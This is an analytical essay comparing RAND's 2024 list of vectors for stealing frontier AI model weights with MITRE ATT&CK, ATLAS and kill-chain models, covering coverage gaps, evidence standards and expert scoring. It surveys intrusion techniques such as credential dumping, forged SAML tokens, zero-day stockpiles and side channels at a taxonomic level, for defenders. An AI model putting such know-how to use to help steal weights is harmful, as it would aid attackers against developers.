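Direct physical access to sensitive systems only partly matches an ATT&CK technique. Someone at a server could type on its keyboard, remove a drive or plug in a device, but Hardware Additions (T1200) covers only plugging in a device. The one procedure listed in MITRE's *Hardware Additions* (2018) is from DarkVishnya, a group that connected cheap laptops and other small computers to its victims' local networks. The entry's detection strategy is to look for new devices on a machine or network, which would miss someone who plugged nothing in. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which MITRE runs, pairs physical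 access "at keyboard or via cable" with the same technique, but only as "related-to", a label too loose to show that they are the same act.

ATT&CK has no entry for the military takeover of a data centre, or for any of the steps normally involved. If the soldiers then connect a device to a server, T1200 applies to that step, but RAND already lists direct access to sensitive systems as a separate vector.

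## Code execution, credentials and access control in both lists

The first four of RAND's nine categories contain 15 of the 38 vectors and cover ordinary network intrusion, so ATT&CK should match these best. The table below compares each vector with version 20 of ATT&CK and names the closest entries. Some vectors include several acts, so a match counts as full if ATT&CK misses only a minor variant and as partial if it misses a main part of the vector.

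| Category | Vector | Match | Closest ATT&CK entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Flaws with a patch that the victim has not installed | Full | T1190 Exploit Public-Facing Application; T1203 Exploitation for Client Execution; T1210 Exploitation of Remote Services |
| | Reported flaws without a complete patch | Full | T1190; T1203; T1210 |
| | Individual zero-days | Full | T1587.004 and T1588.005 (developing or obtaining exploits), then T1190, T1203 or T1210 |
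| | Zero-days at scale | Partial | T1588.006 Vulnerabilities |
| Compromising existing credentials | Social engineering | Full | T1566 Phishing; T1684 Social Engineering |
| | Guessing or cracking passwords | Full | T1110.001 Password Guessing; T1110.002 Password Cracking |
| | Using exposed credentials | Full | T1552 Unsecured Credentials; T1040 Network Sniffing |
| | Expanding illegitimate access | Full | T1068 Exploitation for Privilege Escalation; T1003 OS Credential Dumping; T1078 Valid Accounts; T1210; others |
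| Undermining the access control system | Weak encryption or authentication | Partial | T1606 Forge Web Credentials; T1649 Steal or Forge Authentication Certificates |
| | Intentional backdoors | Partial | T1195 Supply Chain Compromise |
| | Code vulnerabilities | Full | T1068; T1212 Exploitation for Credential Access; T1556 Modify Authentication Process |
| | Secret material that breaks a protocol | Full | T1588.003 Code Signing Certificates; T1588.004 Digital Certificates; T1606.002 SAML Tokens; T1649 |
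| Bypassing the primary security system | Misconfiguration, or a policy nobody put into practice | Full | T1190; T1530 Data from Cloud Storage |
| | Extra, less secure copies | Partial | T1005 Data from Local System; T1530 |
| | Alternative, less secure ways to log in | Full | T1133 External Remote Services; T1078 |

Most of the vectors appear in both lists because attackers use them against every kind of company. A stolen password works the same way whether it opens a model checkpoint or a payroll file. RAND's experts disagreed relatively little about these four categories, and much more about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence.

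Exposed credentials count as a full match with ATT&CK's Unsecured Credentials, even though ATT&CK doesn't cover every example RAND gives. RAND cites a finding that 57% of employees write passwords on sticky notes, and ATT&CK has no entry for reading a note on somebody's desk. But most of RAND's other examples are digital, such as passwords in public GitHub code and access keys left in Python packages, and Unsecured Credentials covers those.

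The gap is larger for weak encryption or authentication. ATT&CK covers attackers who forge a login credential, but hardly covers those who break the encryption scheme itself. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Using MITRE ATT&CK® to Describe Vulnerabilities*, a guide to expressing software flaws as ATT&CK techniques, offers only Brute Force (T1110) for general cryptographic problems. Brute force means trying many possibilities, while codebreakers look for a mathematical shortcut. In 2008, academics used a weakness in MD5, an algorithm used in digital signatures, to create a fake certificate authority, one of the bodies that vouch for the identity of websites. RAND expects that only a few states could break a foundational encryption scheme, but says a state that did could use the method 10,000 times a year.

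Intentional backdoors are a partial match for a similar reason. Supply Chain Compromise covers tampering with a product before it reaches the victim, but not planting a weakness in a standard that many products follow. The export version of TETRA, a radio standard used by police forces, limited encryption keys to 32 bits from 1995, and the public learned of this only in 2023. A modern computer can try all of the roughly four billion possible 32-bit keys.

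### One vector, many techniques

"Expanding illegitimate access" is the broadest of the 15 vectors. It covers attackers who use the access they have to get credentials that give them more. In the Sands Hotel hack, the attackers broke into a poorly protected test server, extracted a senior systems engineer's credentials with the tool Mimikatz, and used them to compromise the rest of the network. An analyst using ATT&CK would record the extraction as OS Credential Dumping, the logins as Valid Accounts, and the spread to other machines under the Lateral Movement tactic. If the attackers had also exploited a flaw to gain administrator permissions, the analyst would add Exploitation for Privilege Escalation.

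RAND's example of the Target breach adds another tactic, Initial Access. The attackers first got into a heating and air-conditioning contractor, then used the contractor's access to Target's network. In ATT&CK, this technique is Trusted Relationship (T1199).

ATT&CK separates these steps because defenders look for them in different places. Reading passwords from memory leaves traces on the machine, while an unusual login appears in the login system's records. Someone deciding how to protect weights may need less detail, because one measure, such as giving each account only the access it needs, can limit several of the steps.

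Both lists can obscure which accounts matter most. Experts told RAND that even in systems with several layers of protection, a few people in operations, the legal department or law enforcement may have "break glass" access, which gives them all the relevant encryption keys in an emergency. ATT&CK would classify an intruder's use of one of these accounts as Valid Accounts, the same label it would give to the use of a receptionist's email login. RAND has no separate vector for these accounts either, but it singles them out as a particular concern in its description of expanding illegitimate access, because they bypass many defences and some of their holders know little about technology. An AI developer could usefully check who has this kind of access.

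### One technique for old and new flaws

Several vectors in the category on running unauthorized code correspond to the same technique, T1190, which MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018) describes as exploiting a weakness in an internet-facing system. Its procedure examples include both flaws already known to the public ("N-days") and new ones ("zero-days"). The group Storm-0501 used N-days, one campaign used a zero-day in the network management product Versa Director, and the group Winter Vivern used both.

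This makes sense for detection. MITRE's detection strategy is to look for an unusual request to a server, then a burst of errors, then the server program starting a command shell or connecting to an outside machine. An attack can produce that sequence whether the flaw is ten years old or known only to the attacker.

Prevention depends much more on the kind of flaw. Installing updates stops attacks on flaws that have a patch, but not on zero-days. Some reported flaws can also remain exploitable after a company installs every update. In a downgrade attack, for instance, the attacker forces two computers to use an old version of a protocol that has a known weakness, and vendors often keep the old version working for customers with old devices. MITRE's page recommends regular updates, separating exposed servers from the rest of the network, and limiting the permissions of the programs they run,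 but it doesn't match these measures to kinds of flaw.

ATT&CK records how the attacker obtained the flaw under a different tactic, Resource Development. MITRE's *Develop Capabilities* (2020) covers attackers who write their own exploits (code or methods that take advantage of a flaw) and gives Volt Typhoon's use of zero-days as an example. A second entry covers buying, stealing or downloading exploits, and a third covers learning about flaws, including by getting into closed vulnerability databases. None of the three entries has a field for how many flaws the attacker holds. MITRE warns that preventive controls cannot easily stop this activity and that the target will rarely see it, because most of it happens elsewhere.

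### Mistakes, and the acts that exploit them

Five of the 15 vectors describe something the defender did or failed to do: leaving software unpatched, exposing credentials, misconfiguring a system, keeping extra copies, and leaving a weaker way to log in. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated exploiting exposed credentials and misconfigurations as feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs.

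In 2023, Microsoft accidentally made 38 terabytes of confidential data public, including backups of employees' computers and more than 30,000 internal messages. The cause was an access token for its Azure cloud that let people read more than Microsoft intended. The weights of a frontier model also take up terabytes, so a mistake of this kind could expose a whole model. Under RAND's approach, the problem existed as soon as someone issued the token, while ATT&CK would have nothing to record until an outsider used it.

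Other schemes also distinguish between kinds of mistake. VERIS, a vocabulary for recording security incidents, has one entry for exploiting a misconfiguration and another for exploiting a vulnerability in code. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense maps both entries to a single ATT&CK technique, *T1190 Exploit Public-Facing Application*. This loses information about the repair, since an administrator can correct a setting the same day, while a flaw in someone else's code may have to wait for the vendor.

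The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's guide translates weaknesses into attacker behaviour in up to three steps: how the attacker exploits the flaw, what they gain at once, and what that allows them to do next. For example, if a system sends passwords unencrypted, the attacker can monitor the network (T1040) to obtain unsecured credentials (T1552), then use them to log in to a valid account (T1078). The guide usually stops there, because an attacker with a working account can do too many different things next. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025) has also linked ATT&CK techniques to the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. These links help a company that already knows which flaws it has, but are less useful for a forgotten file, because the catalogue only covers software flaws.

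The mistake is the better starting point for a developer protecting its weights, because the developer can look for it before an attack, and fixing it protects against everyone who might have used it. Detection is also less useful than usual here, because the developer cannot recall a stolen copy.

ATT&CK does give advice about mistakes. For example, its mitigations for T1190 include checking that every service open to the internet is meant to be. But this advice is attached to particular attacks, so a defender has to think of the attack first. A company can't find all its own mistakes, but monitoring for suspicious behaviour may catch an intruder who used one it missed. It makes sense to look for mistakes first and then monitor for suspicious behaviour, especially on the machines that hold weights.

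### Do these categories add anything to ATT&CK?

A sceptic could argue that a developer who uses ATT&CK can skip these four categories. ATT&CK describes nearly all the same acts, usually in more detail, and gives examples from named groups and advice on prevention and detection. MITRE also released two new versions in 2026, while RAND's list dates from 2024. RAND expects most security experts to be familiar with a majority of its vectors, and says it includes the more mundane ones as an introduction for other readers. Zero-days at scale, stolen signing keys and extra copies of weights are good tests of this argument.

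Suppose a company keeps its weights on a server that staff can reach only through a remote-access system and then a gateway computer, with monitoring software on both. An attacker with two zero-days might get through the remote-access system and the gateway, but the monitoring software could still raise an alarm. An attacker with fifty may also have one for the monitoring software, and spares in case a vendor fixes any of them. ATT&CK has an entry for exploiting the monitoring software, Exploitation for Defense Impairment (T1687), but an analyst who recorded all three exploits would have nowhere to note that the attacker had 47 more.

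RAND calls this a qualitative difference in the threat, and I think the example bears that out.

 To stop the attacker with fifty, the company would have to cut down the software and connections that an attacker can reach.

Few attackers could buy such a stock. RAND cites market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day, so fifty at the top price would cost $125 million, over twelve times the budget of an OC4 operation. A state can build a stock in other ways, for instance through a disclosure law like China's or by keeping the flaws its own agencies find. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an average of 6.9 years between an exploit developer finding a zero-day and an outsider disclosing it, so a stock can last for years.

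The size of an attacker's stock of zero-days describes the attacker, so it arguably belongs in RAND's operational capacity classes and not in a list of attacks. But ATT&CK has no equivalent of those classes, so a company using ATT&CK alone would miss the difference between attackers with large and small stocks. A better reason for caution is that RAND's experts disagreed about zero-days at scale more than about most vectors. The difference matters for planning, but it is uncertain how many attackers have a large stock.

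MITRE's *Forge Web Credentials* (2020) covers the use of stolen signing keys. When an employee signs in once to use several services, the company's login system often issues a SAML token, a signed statement of who the person is and what they may do. The services trust the signature, so an attacker with the signing certificate can write tokens with any permissions and any lifetime. The group APT29 did this in the SolarWinds breach. MITRE recommends that defenders look for validly signed tokens with no matching sign-in record, and replace the signing certificate twice in quick succession to invalidate the forgeries.

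MITRE's *Steal or Forge Authentication Certificates* (2022) gives similar detail on the private keys of a company's own certificate authority, which let an attacker create credentials that keep working after the victim resets passwords. RAND's entry on secret material has four examples and no advice on detection. It does cover the fact that the secret can belong to someone other than the victim, as in the 2011 breach of the certificate authority DigiNotar, which exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. But MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020) also covers theft from certificate authorities.

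RAND's entry still has one small advantage, which is that it covers only secrets that undermine a whole protocol or platform. MITRE's entry on code-signing certificates, which verify a program's author, covers any stolen certificate, however few people rely on it. For a team defending a login system, ATT&CK's practical advice is more useful than this distinction.

The sceptic's argument fails when there are extra copies of the weights. A training run can leave behind old checkpoints, a researcher may make a temporary copy and forget it, and backups may sit in storage that the security team does not monitor. A checkpoint from late in training may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Copying one of these files from a server is the ATT&CK technique Data from Local System, as is copying the main file. But the extra copy may have almost no protection, because the company has built its defences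 around the main file.

ATT&CK also misses many of the ways people lose copies of data. RAND gives four examples: a stolen laptop with records on 17.5 million veterans and military personnel, Uber backups that attackers took from a less secure environment, hard drives that companies threw away without properly erasing them, and a USB stick that a Heathrow Airport employee dropped in the street. Only the Uber case was a network intrusion. Unlike any ATT&CK technique, RAND's entry implies that a developer should find every copy of the weights, delete those it doesn't need and protect the rest as well as the original.

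The rating for extra copies is the most debatable in the table, because someone could assign lost laptops and drives to RAND's physical access vectors and count the rest as a full match. With extra copies counted as a partial match, 11 of the 15 vectors match fully and four match partially.

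## Evidence: observed attacks and expected attacks

ATT&CK, ATLAS and RAND's list also differ in how much evidence an attack needs before it gets an entry, but ATT&CK and RAND's list both include some observed attacks and some expected ones. RAND found real cases for the vast majority of its 38 vectors, and MITRE accepts some techniques that nobody has reported an attacker using.

### What MITRE and RAND accept as evidence

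Strom and colleagues explain that ATT&CK draws mostly on public reports about advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups, often working for states, that stay in a victim's network for a long time. MITRE relies on real incidents to exclude theoretical techniques that attackers are unlikely to use because the techniques are difficult or not very useful.

But most of the incidents that defenders discover never become public, according to the same paper. MITRE therefore also considers private and circumstantial evidence, and includes some techniques from published red-team research because attackers have copied such research before. For Linux and macOS, where there are fewer reports on advanced groups than for Windows, MITRE may use reports about other attackers if the technique fits how advanced groups usually behave. This matters to AI developers because their training clusters mostly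 run Linux.

RAND admitted a vector to its 2024 list if it met any one of three conditions:

1. RAND found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world.
2. A majority of the experts who commented on it considered it nascent but likely.
3. Several experts testified that real cases existed but that the evidence was not public.

RAND used the second condition for several of the AI-specific vectors and the third for a few advanced vectors that some states use. The table lists these conditions alongside the four categories of evidence in MITRE's design paper.

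| MITRE's category | What it covers | Closest RAND condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | Public sources report that attackers use the technique | Evidence of real-world use |
| Reported, non-public | Private sources report its use, and the technique itself is publicly known | Expert testimony |
| Underreported | Attackers probably use it, but sensitivities about sources make reports hard to collect or share | Expert testimony |
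| Unreported | No public or private source reports its use; may include published red-team research | Majority view that it is nascent but likely |

The two lists' rules are more similar than their reputations suggest. One difference is that MITRE's staff use their discretion in the last two categories, while RAND's second condition depends on a majority of experts. RAND set no minimum number of commenters for that condition, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, so two experts out of three could in principle have been enough to meet it.

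In a revision of its ATT&CK design paper, MITRE (2020) ruled out leaked or classified information as a basis for ATT&CK's threat intelligence. It wants users to be able to trace and evaluate its sources. RAND, by contrast, cites press reports about the Snowden disclosures and a leak of CIA hacking tools in its entries on intentional backdoors and zero-days. These leaks are some of the best public evidence of what the most capable states do, so excluding them probably makes ATT&CK's coverage of those attackers weaker.

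The five-part test that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used for their 2026 list is looser, because it accepts feasibility without a recorded case.

The procedure examples on each ATT&CK page give some idea of the evidence. A page with few examples, or none, is a reason for caution. RAND gives examples in an appendix, but its table of vectors does not show which of the three conditions each vector met.

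### ATLAS's maturity labels

ATLAS deals with this more directly. In September 2025, MITRE added a "technique maturity" label with three possible values:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident against a system that uses AI.

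The Center for Threat-Informed Defense reports that users can now filter the ATLAS matrix by maturity, which helps them separate emerging threats from established ones.

RAND's AI-specific vectors could carry the same labels. Compromise of the machine-learning supply chain would count as realized, because of the malicious torchtriton package. Model extraction would probably count as demonstrated, because researchers have used ordinary API access to recover one part of the weights of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrices. That is far short of recovering a whole model, and RAND's experts gave opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible" on whether anyone could do so.

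A maturity label therefore shows whether a technique works at all, but not how close it would get a thief to a usable copy of the weights. The label is also only a minimum, because if a state has secretly used a technique that researchers have only demonstrated, the label will stay at "demonstrated" until somebody publishes a case of its use.

### What a lack of published cases shows

Rare attacks are likely to be missing from any list of published cases, even if nobody tries especially hard to hide them. For illustration, suppose each use of a technique has a 2% chance of becoming public. The chance that *n* uses all stay secret is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one published case is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is small when *n* is small.

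| Times attackers have used the technique | Chance of at least one published case |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 200 | 98% |

Suppose attackers have used each of 20 techniques 200 times and each of another 20 three times. A catalogue of published cases would contain nearly all of the common techniques and probably only one of the rare ones. If the most capable states are the ones using the rare techniques, the catalogue would lack the entries that a developer trying to reach SL5 most needs.

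The gap grows if top operations are also better hidden. If each use has a 0.5% chance of being published, three uses have only a 1.5% chance of producing a published case.

However, the same calculation shows how little anyone can infer from a lack of published cases. The chance of there being no published case is 94% if attackers have used a technique three times, and 100% if they have never used it. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely, and then found no published case, should still put the chance of three uses at about 48%. A lack of published cases is therefore very weak evidence against a rare attack, and no evidence for one. Any reason to expect the attack must come from elsewhere, such as a demonstration or an expert who knows of a secret case.

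In practice, the chances that different operations become public are not independent. One leak can expose dozens of operations at once, and 200 uses of the same undetected tool might all stay hidden.

Collecting more data on detected attacks does not remove the bias. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense analysed over a million security events from 26 months, all labelled with ATT&CK techniques. It warns that the data covers detected events, not necessarily all attacks. A technique may seem to become more common only because defenders have become better at noticing it. Software generated most of the labels, and nobody checked them by hand. The organisations involved included a bank, a hospital company and several security firms, but no frontier AI developer.

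### The case for listing expected attacks

The argument for including attacks that nobody has published a case of has three premises:

1. The most capable attackers' operations rarely become public.
2. A list of published cases therefore leaves out their methods.
3. Some defences take years to build, so a developer that waits for a published case will be too late.

The first premise rests mainly on what national security experts told RAND about attacks they knew of. Outsiders can't check this testimony, and people who have spent their careers on state espionage may overestimate how much of it occurs. Security companies also publish many reports on state-backed groups, and ATT&CK depends on them, but these reports show only that states sometimes get caught, not how often. RAND cites a Washington Post report, based on leaked documents, that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber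 operations in 2011. It also notes that the US National Security Agency knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking ciphers, by 1974, over a decade before researchers made it public. The premise is probably true, although nobody outside government can say what share of operations stays secret.

The second premise is weaker, because a secret operation can use familiar methods. An intelligence agency may well start with a stolen password. RAND judged that only eight of its 38 attack vectors were likely to be infeasible for OC1 to OC3 attackers but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Less capable attackers could use most of the others, so published cases of those are more likely.

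A lack of published cases also explains only some of the differences between RAND's list and ATT&CK. ATT&CK leaves out bribery, for example, because of its scope, even though bribery is one of the best-documented ways of stealing secrets. The second premise supports the narrower claim that a list of published cases may miss a handful of advanced methods.

The third premise is strongest for buildings and staff. RAND expects that SL5 would require developers to rethink how they build data centres, and that some of the work could take years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that the isolated facilities in their own top level need specialised construction, strict accreditation and possibly coordination with the government. A developer also has to prevent even the first theft, because it cannot recall stolen weights.

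However, this reasoning applies to any attack someone can imagine. It gives a developer a reason to start early, but no way to choose which attacks to prepare for. Preparing for the wrong one can be expensive, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would significantly reduce productivity or collaboration.

A developer can limit this burden by starting the slow measures early and delaying the disruptive ones. For instance, it could choose a site with room for a shielded facility without yet banning its researchers from working at home. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly recommend early planning because it keeps stronger protection possible even if the developer does not know when it will need it.

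The argument therefore works best for attacks that take years to defend against and that developers have some positive reason to expect. Waiting is more reasonable if a developer could block an attack within a week of the first report, although the developer would still be relying on someone else to be the first victim.

### How RAND collected expert judgments

For attacks without published cases, the positive reason often has to come from experts. RAND's 32 interviewees (31 in the conclusion of its report) had these backgrounds:

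| Background | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Senior information security staff at frontier AI companies | 8 |
| Other senior staff at frontier AI companies | 6 |
| Government national security staff specialising in information security | 6 |
| Information security experts from industry | 6 |
| Independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations | 4 |
| Insider threat experts | 2 |

The experts first estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then showed them its draft scores and asked for corrections. After that, it held workshops where they could discuss the scores in person. RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong.

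A score is a rough estimate of how likely it is that a single operation could carry out the attack against an average technology company with about SL1 protection. If the vector involves defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes the company has it. The score also reflects whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and risk. A low score for an armed break-in could therefore mean that attackers can't do it or that they don't want to, and these call for different responses. An attacker's willingness could change quickly if the weights became more valuable.

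Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND could not calculate a true average and describes the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion. It also disregarded estimates that contradicted the evidence, such as a claim that a class of attackers could not do something it had already done several times. This is sensible, but it probably raises scores overall, because a single published case can show that an attack is feasible, while a lack of cases can hardly ever show that it isn't.

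The scores influence RAND's recommendations to developers. As a starting point, a defence against a vector goes into the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1. If two experts gave a vector a 1 for OC4 attackers and a third gave it a 4, the average would be 2, and the defence would go into SL4 even though most of the experts considered the attack infeasible. RAND adjusted the levels through further consultation, but small differences near the bottom of the scale can still matter a lot.

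### Where the experts disagreed

RAND's experts disagreed about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence, and nontrivial access to data or networks. Their responses varied particularly on side channels, such as a machine's radio emissions, and on zero-days at scale. They agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5.

This pattern partly reflects the public evidence. Side channels have a large academic literature, but much less is public about how often states use them. A shortage of published cases can't fully explain the pattern, though, because human intelligence operations such as bribery have a long public history. The experts may have agreed that bribery happens but disagreed about how often it would work at an AI company.

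Most experts agreed that nobody really knew how feasible the AI-specific attacks were. A middling score could therefore reflect shared uncertainty about one of these attacks or, for side channels, a sharp split between confident experts, and readers can't tell which from a single number. Publishing the range of answers beside each score would help, as would recording whether each expert knew of an actual case or was making an inference.

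Because the experts disagreed about attacks, they also disagreed about defences. They mostly agreed on what belonged in SL1 and SL2, but some thought that SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Both groups would therefore consider much of the SL5 benchmark a waste of money. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a developer could not protect its weights without cutting the number to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

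Experts agreed more about insiders, whom they generally considered a significant risk that deserved significant effort. A developer can act on this judgment with more confidence than on any single score for OC5.

### The 2026 exercise

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their ratings for the theft of research ideas on a smaller exercise with twenty experts in May 2025, ten at a workshop in San Francisco and ten remotely. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Before the workshop, participants filled in worksheets on how feasible the attacks were and how well defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of answers to calculate "gap scores", which showed where a security level looked too weak or too strong for the attackers it was supposed to stop.

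The participants gave yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. This makes the scores hard to compare with those from 2024. A 3 could mean that half the participants thought an attack was feasible and half did not, even if none thought it was moderately feasible. The participants were also rating attacks to steal ideas, not weights, so their answers do not update the 2024 scores for weights.

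The group was small for the range of attacks it covered. Three participants specialised in human intelligence and three in hardware security, but only one in supply chain attacks and one in AI research. The group still rated software supply chain attacks as highly feasible for attackers at every level. The number of malicious packages found in public software repositories makes this rating plausible, but a developer should give those cases more weight than the rating.

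Participants' backgrounds seem to have affected their views. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection, such as soundproofing and shielding against radio emissions, was necessary or worth the cost. Most of those from the intelligence community considered it essential against states. They may have known about attacks the others hadn't heard of, or they may have been used to working in buildings with such protection. An outsider can't tell which, and the same problem affects the vectors that RAND included because experts testified to unpublished cases.

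### Evidence from other thefts

Most of RAND's real-world examples involve theft of things other than model weights, such as passwords, customer records, cryptocurrency or diplomatic messages. RAND acknowledges that examples of AI-specific attacks are still scarce. How relevant the other examples are to weight theft depends on whether the same methods would work in the same way on a very large file.

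The comparison is close for stolen passwords, because a stolen password works the same way whatever the account can open. It is also fairly close for bribery, since an employee with access to a checkpoint may need money as much as one with access to bank records. It is much less close for side channels. RAND cites researchers who used $3,000 worth of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside the room. A key is tiny, but many experts think a full set of weights would leak too slowly for this to be feasible. The example is therefore evidence that side channels could be used to steal the key that protects the weights, which is how RAND suggests an attacker might use them.

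Some of the examples are only loosely similar to the attack they illustrate. RAND's example of access approved by an organisation's leaders is Carnivore, an internet wiretap that the FBI could use with a court's permission. This shows that a government can get access through legal channels, but not that executives would secretly sell it. RAND's example of military takeover is the soldiers who entered data centres during the 2021 coup in Myanmar. They took control of facilities in their own country, which is much easier than seizing facilities abroad.

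In other cases, the comparison may understate the danger. The victims in RAND's report include American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, which probably had better security than the average technology company. If an attack worked against them, an AI developer with weaker defences has good reason to take it seriously.

RAND searched for successful attacks, so its examples don't show how many attempts failed. They can show that an attack is possible, and sometimes which class of attacker managed it, but not whether its feasibility should be rated 2 or 4. A developer needs that rating to decide how much to spend.

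A developer can get more direct evidence by trying to steal its own weights. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes automated and manual attempts to do this. Such tests use the real files, storage and network, so they don't rely on comparing weights with passwords or customer records. But the testers can only try methods they know how to use, and a state may know others.

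## Kill chains: single vectors and intrusions in several stages

RAND's experts scored one attack vector at a time, but a thief starting outside a company will usually need several to copy the weights. Kill-chain models describe how the steps of an intrusion fit together.

### Lockheed Martin's seven stages

The term "kill chain" comes from the US military, whose doctrine for attacking a target has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A failure at any step interrupts the whole process. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) applied this idea to intruders, who must also complete a series of steps. They worked for Lockheed Martin and had studied years of attempts to break into its network. The table lists their seven stages and one defence they suggest for each.

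| Stage | What the intruder does | A possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Chooses and researches targets, for instance from mailing lists | Analysing visits to the company's website |
| Weaponization | Hides an exploit and a remote-access program in a file such as a PDF | Network intrusion detection |
| Delivery | Gets the file to the victim by email, website or USB stick | Staff who notice suspicious emails |
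| Exploitation | Runs the hidden code, usually through a software flaw | Installing patches |
| Installation | Installs the remote-access program so as to keep access | Antivirus software |
| Command and control | Operates the victim's machine through an outside server | Firewall rules |
| Actions on objectives | Does what they came to do, typically copying data out | Decoy systems |

Hutchins and colleagues argue that "just one mitigation" is enough to stop an intruder, because the intruder must complete every stage. They conclude that attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders, contrary to the common view that an attacker has to succeed only once.

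This shows only that a defence can stop one attempt. Hutchins and colleagues expect skilled groups to keep trying, so they also argue that defenders can learn from repeated attempts. Intruders reuse some tools because developing new ones for every attempt is expensive. A defender who studies each failed attempt closely can recognise the reused parts next time, even if the intruder has improved everything else.

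Their example is a series of three emails from March 2009. The first, on 3 March, went to five people and carried a PDF that exploited a flaw Adobe had announced but not yet patched. The second came a day later, from the same sender and with the same exploit. On 23 March the intruders sent a third email from a new address, with a PowerPoint file that exploited a zero-day Microsoft did not acknowledge for another ten days. The defenders still blocked it, because the intruders had connected through the same internet address as for the second email and the file contained the same remote-access program as before.

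This is good evidence that a company can stop a zero-day without knowing about the flaw, but weaker evidence that attackers have no advantage, because it is a single success that the defenders chose to publish. An intruder who changed every component between attempts would have left the defenders nothing to recognise, and might not have appeared in their records.

### Intruders who skip stages

The seven stages describe an outsider who breaks in with malicious software. A thief who logs in with a stolen password may not need to build a weapon, exploit a flaw or install anything. A bribed engineer who copies a checkpoint starts at the seventh stage, so defences at the first six can't stop the theft.

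*Using An Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model To Increase Attack Resiliency* (Malone, 2016) quotes two critics of the cyber kill chain. Patrick Reidy, speaking about insider threats at the FBI, called the model excellent for external attacks but said it "doesn't exactly work for insider threats". Giora Engel wrote that it reinforces "perimeter-focused, malware-prevention thinking". *Comprehensive Cyberattack Chain* (2023) describes the best-known models as technological and mainly reactive.

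Hutchins and colleagues wanted defenders to detect intruders before the exploit ran, so the charge that their kill chain is reactive is a little unfair. They also cited other researchers who had divided insider crime into phases, so a kill chain can describe an insider if it has different stages. For the bribed engineer, these might be recruitment, payment, copying and handover.

A more important weakness for weight theft is that the kill chain puts everything an intruder does after taking control of one machine into a single stage, "actions on objectives". That stage includes searching the network, stealing more passwords, moving between machines and copying the data. An intruder who starts on a receptionist's laptop still has most of the work to do, and the kill chain gives a defender little help in dividing it up.

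Paul Pols addressed this in a master's thesis at Leiden University, *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*. His Unified Kill Chain, from 2017, combines Lockheed Martin's stages with ATT&CK's tactics. It has 18 phases, which online notes by adrianbacceli list in three groups:

- **In:** reconnaissance, resource development, delivery, social engineering, exploitation, persistence, defense evasion, command and control.
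- **Through:** pivoting (using one compromised machine to reach others), discovery, privilege escalation, execution, credential access, lateral movement.
- **Out:** collection, exfiltration, impact, objectives.

The six phases in the middle group give a defender chances to stop an intruder who is already inside. Portland State University's *Adversary Models*, a course page on these frameworks, explains that the phases can repeat. An intruder may get in several times to have a spare way back in, and may move through the network in several waves before taking anything. Pols's white paper, *Unified Kill Chain*, adds that an attacker who fails at one phase may keep trying other tactics until they reach their goal.

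Allowing for intruders who repeat a phase or replace a failed tactic is more realistic, but it weakens the original argument, because blocking one tactic may only delay them. The white paper therefore recommends several layers of defence and planning on the assumption that someone has already got in. The Unified Kill Chain also fits the case of the bribed engineer poorly. It can describe the theft from collection onwards, but it has no phase for the recruitment that made the theft possible, unless an analyst stretches "social engineering" to cover an employee whom nobody deceived.

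### Why ATT&CK's tactics are not a chain

Microsoft points out that ATT&CK uses stages similar to the kill chain's but doesn't put them in a linear order. ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order because each one is a goal, which an intruder can pursue many times or never. They look like stages because MITRE prints them in columns, from reconnaissance on the left to impact on the right.

An intruder might steal a password from one machine (credential access), use it to enter a second (lateral movement), look around there (discovery) and find another password (credential access again). They may repeat this loop ten times before they reach a server that holds weights. But an intruder who copies the weights within an hour of getting in may not need persistence.

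A company therefore can't assume that every thief depends on every tactic. Blocking every known persistence technique would stop an intruder who needs months inside the network, but not one who needs only an afternoon. To establish the order of events in a particular intrusion, an analyst has to use the timestamps in the logs, and can then label the events with techniques.

### What a flat list leaves out

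RAND acknowledges that its vectors are a subset of the kill chain, and that they reflect the rest of the chain and an attacker's skill at stringing vectors together only where these influenced the experts' advice on security levels.

The list has no order, so "using exposed credentials" could be the first step of a theft or the last, and the right response depends on which it is. The company may have weeks to catch the intruder if the credential opens an email account, but very little time if it opens the storage that holds the checkpoints.

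The list also does not state the preconditions for each vector. For example, an attacker must get hold of a chip before penetrating its hardware protections, and must have some illegitimate access before expanding it. Readers can infer many of these dependencies from the vectors' names, but others vary with how the company has arranged its network.

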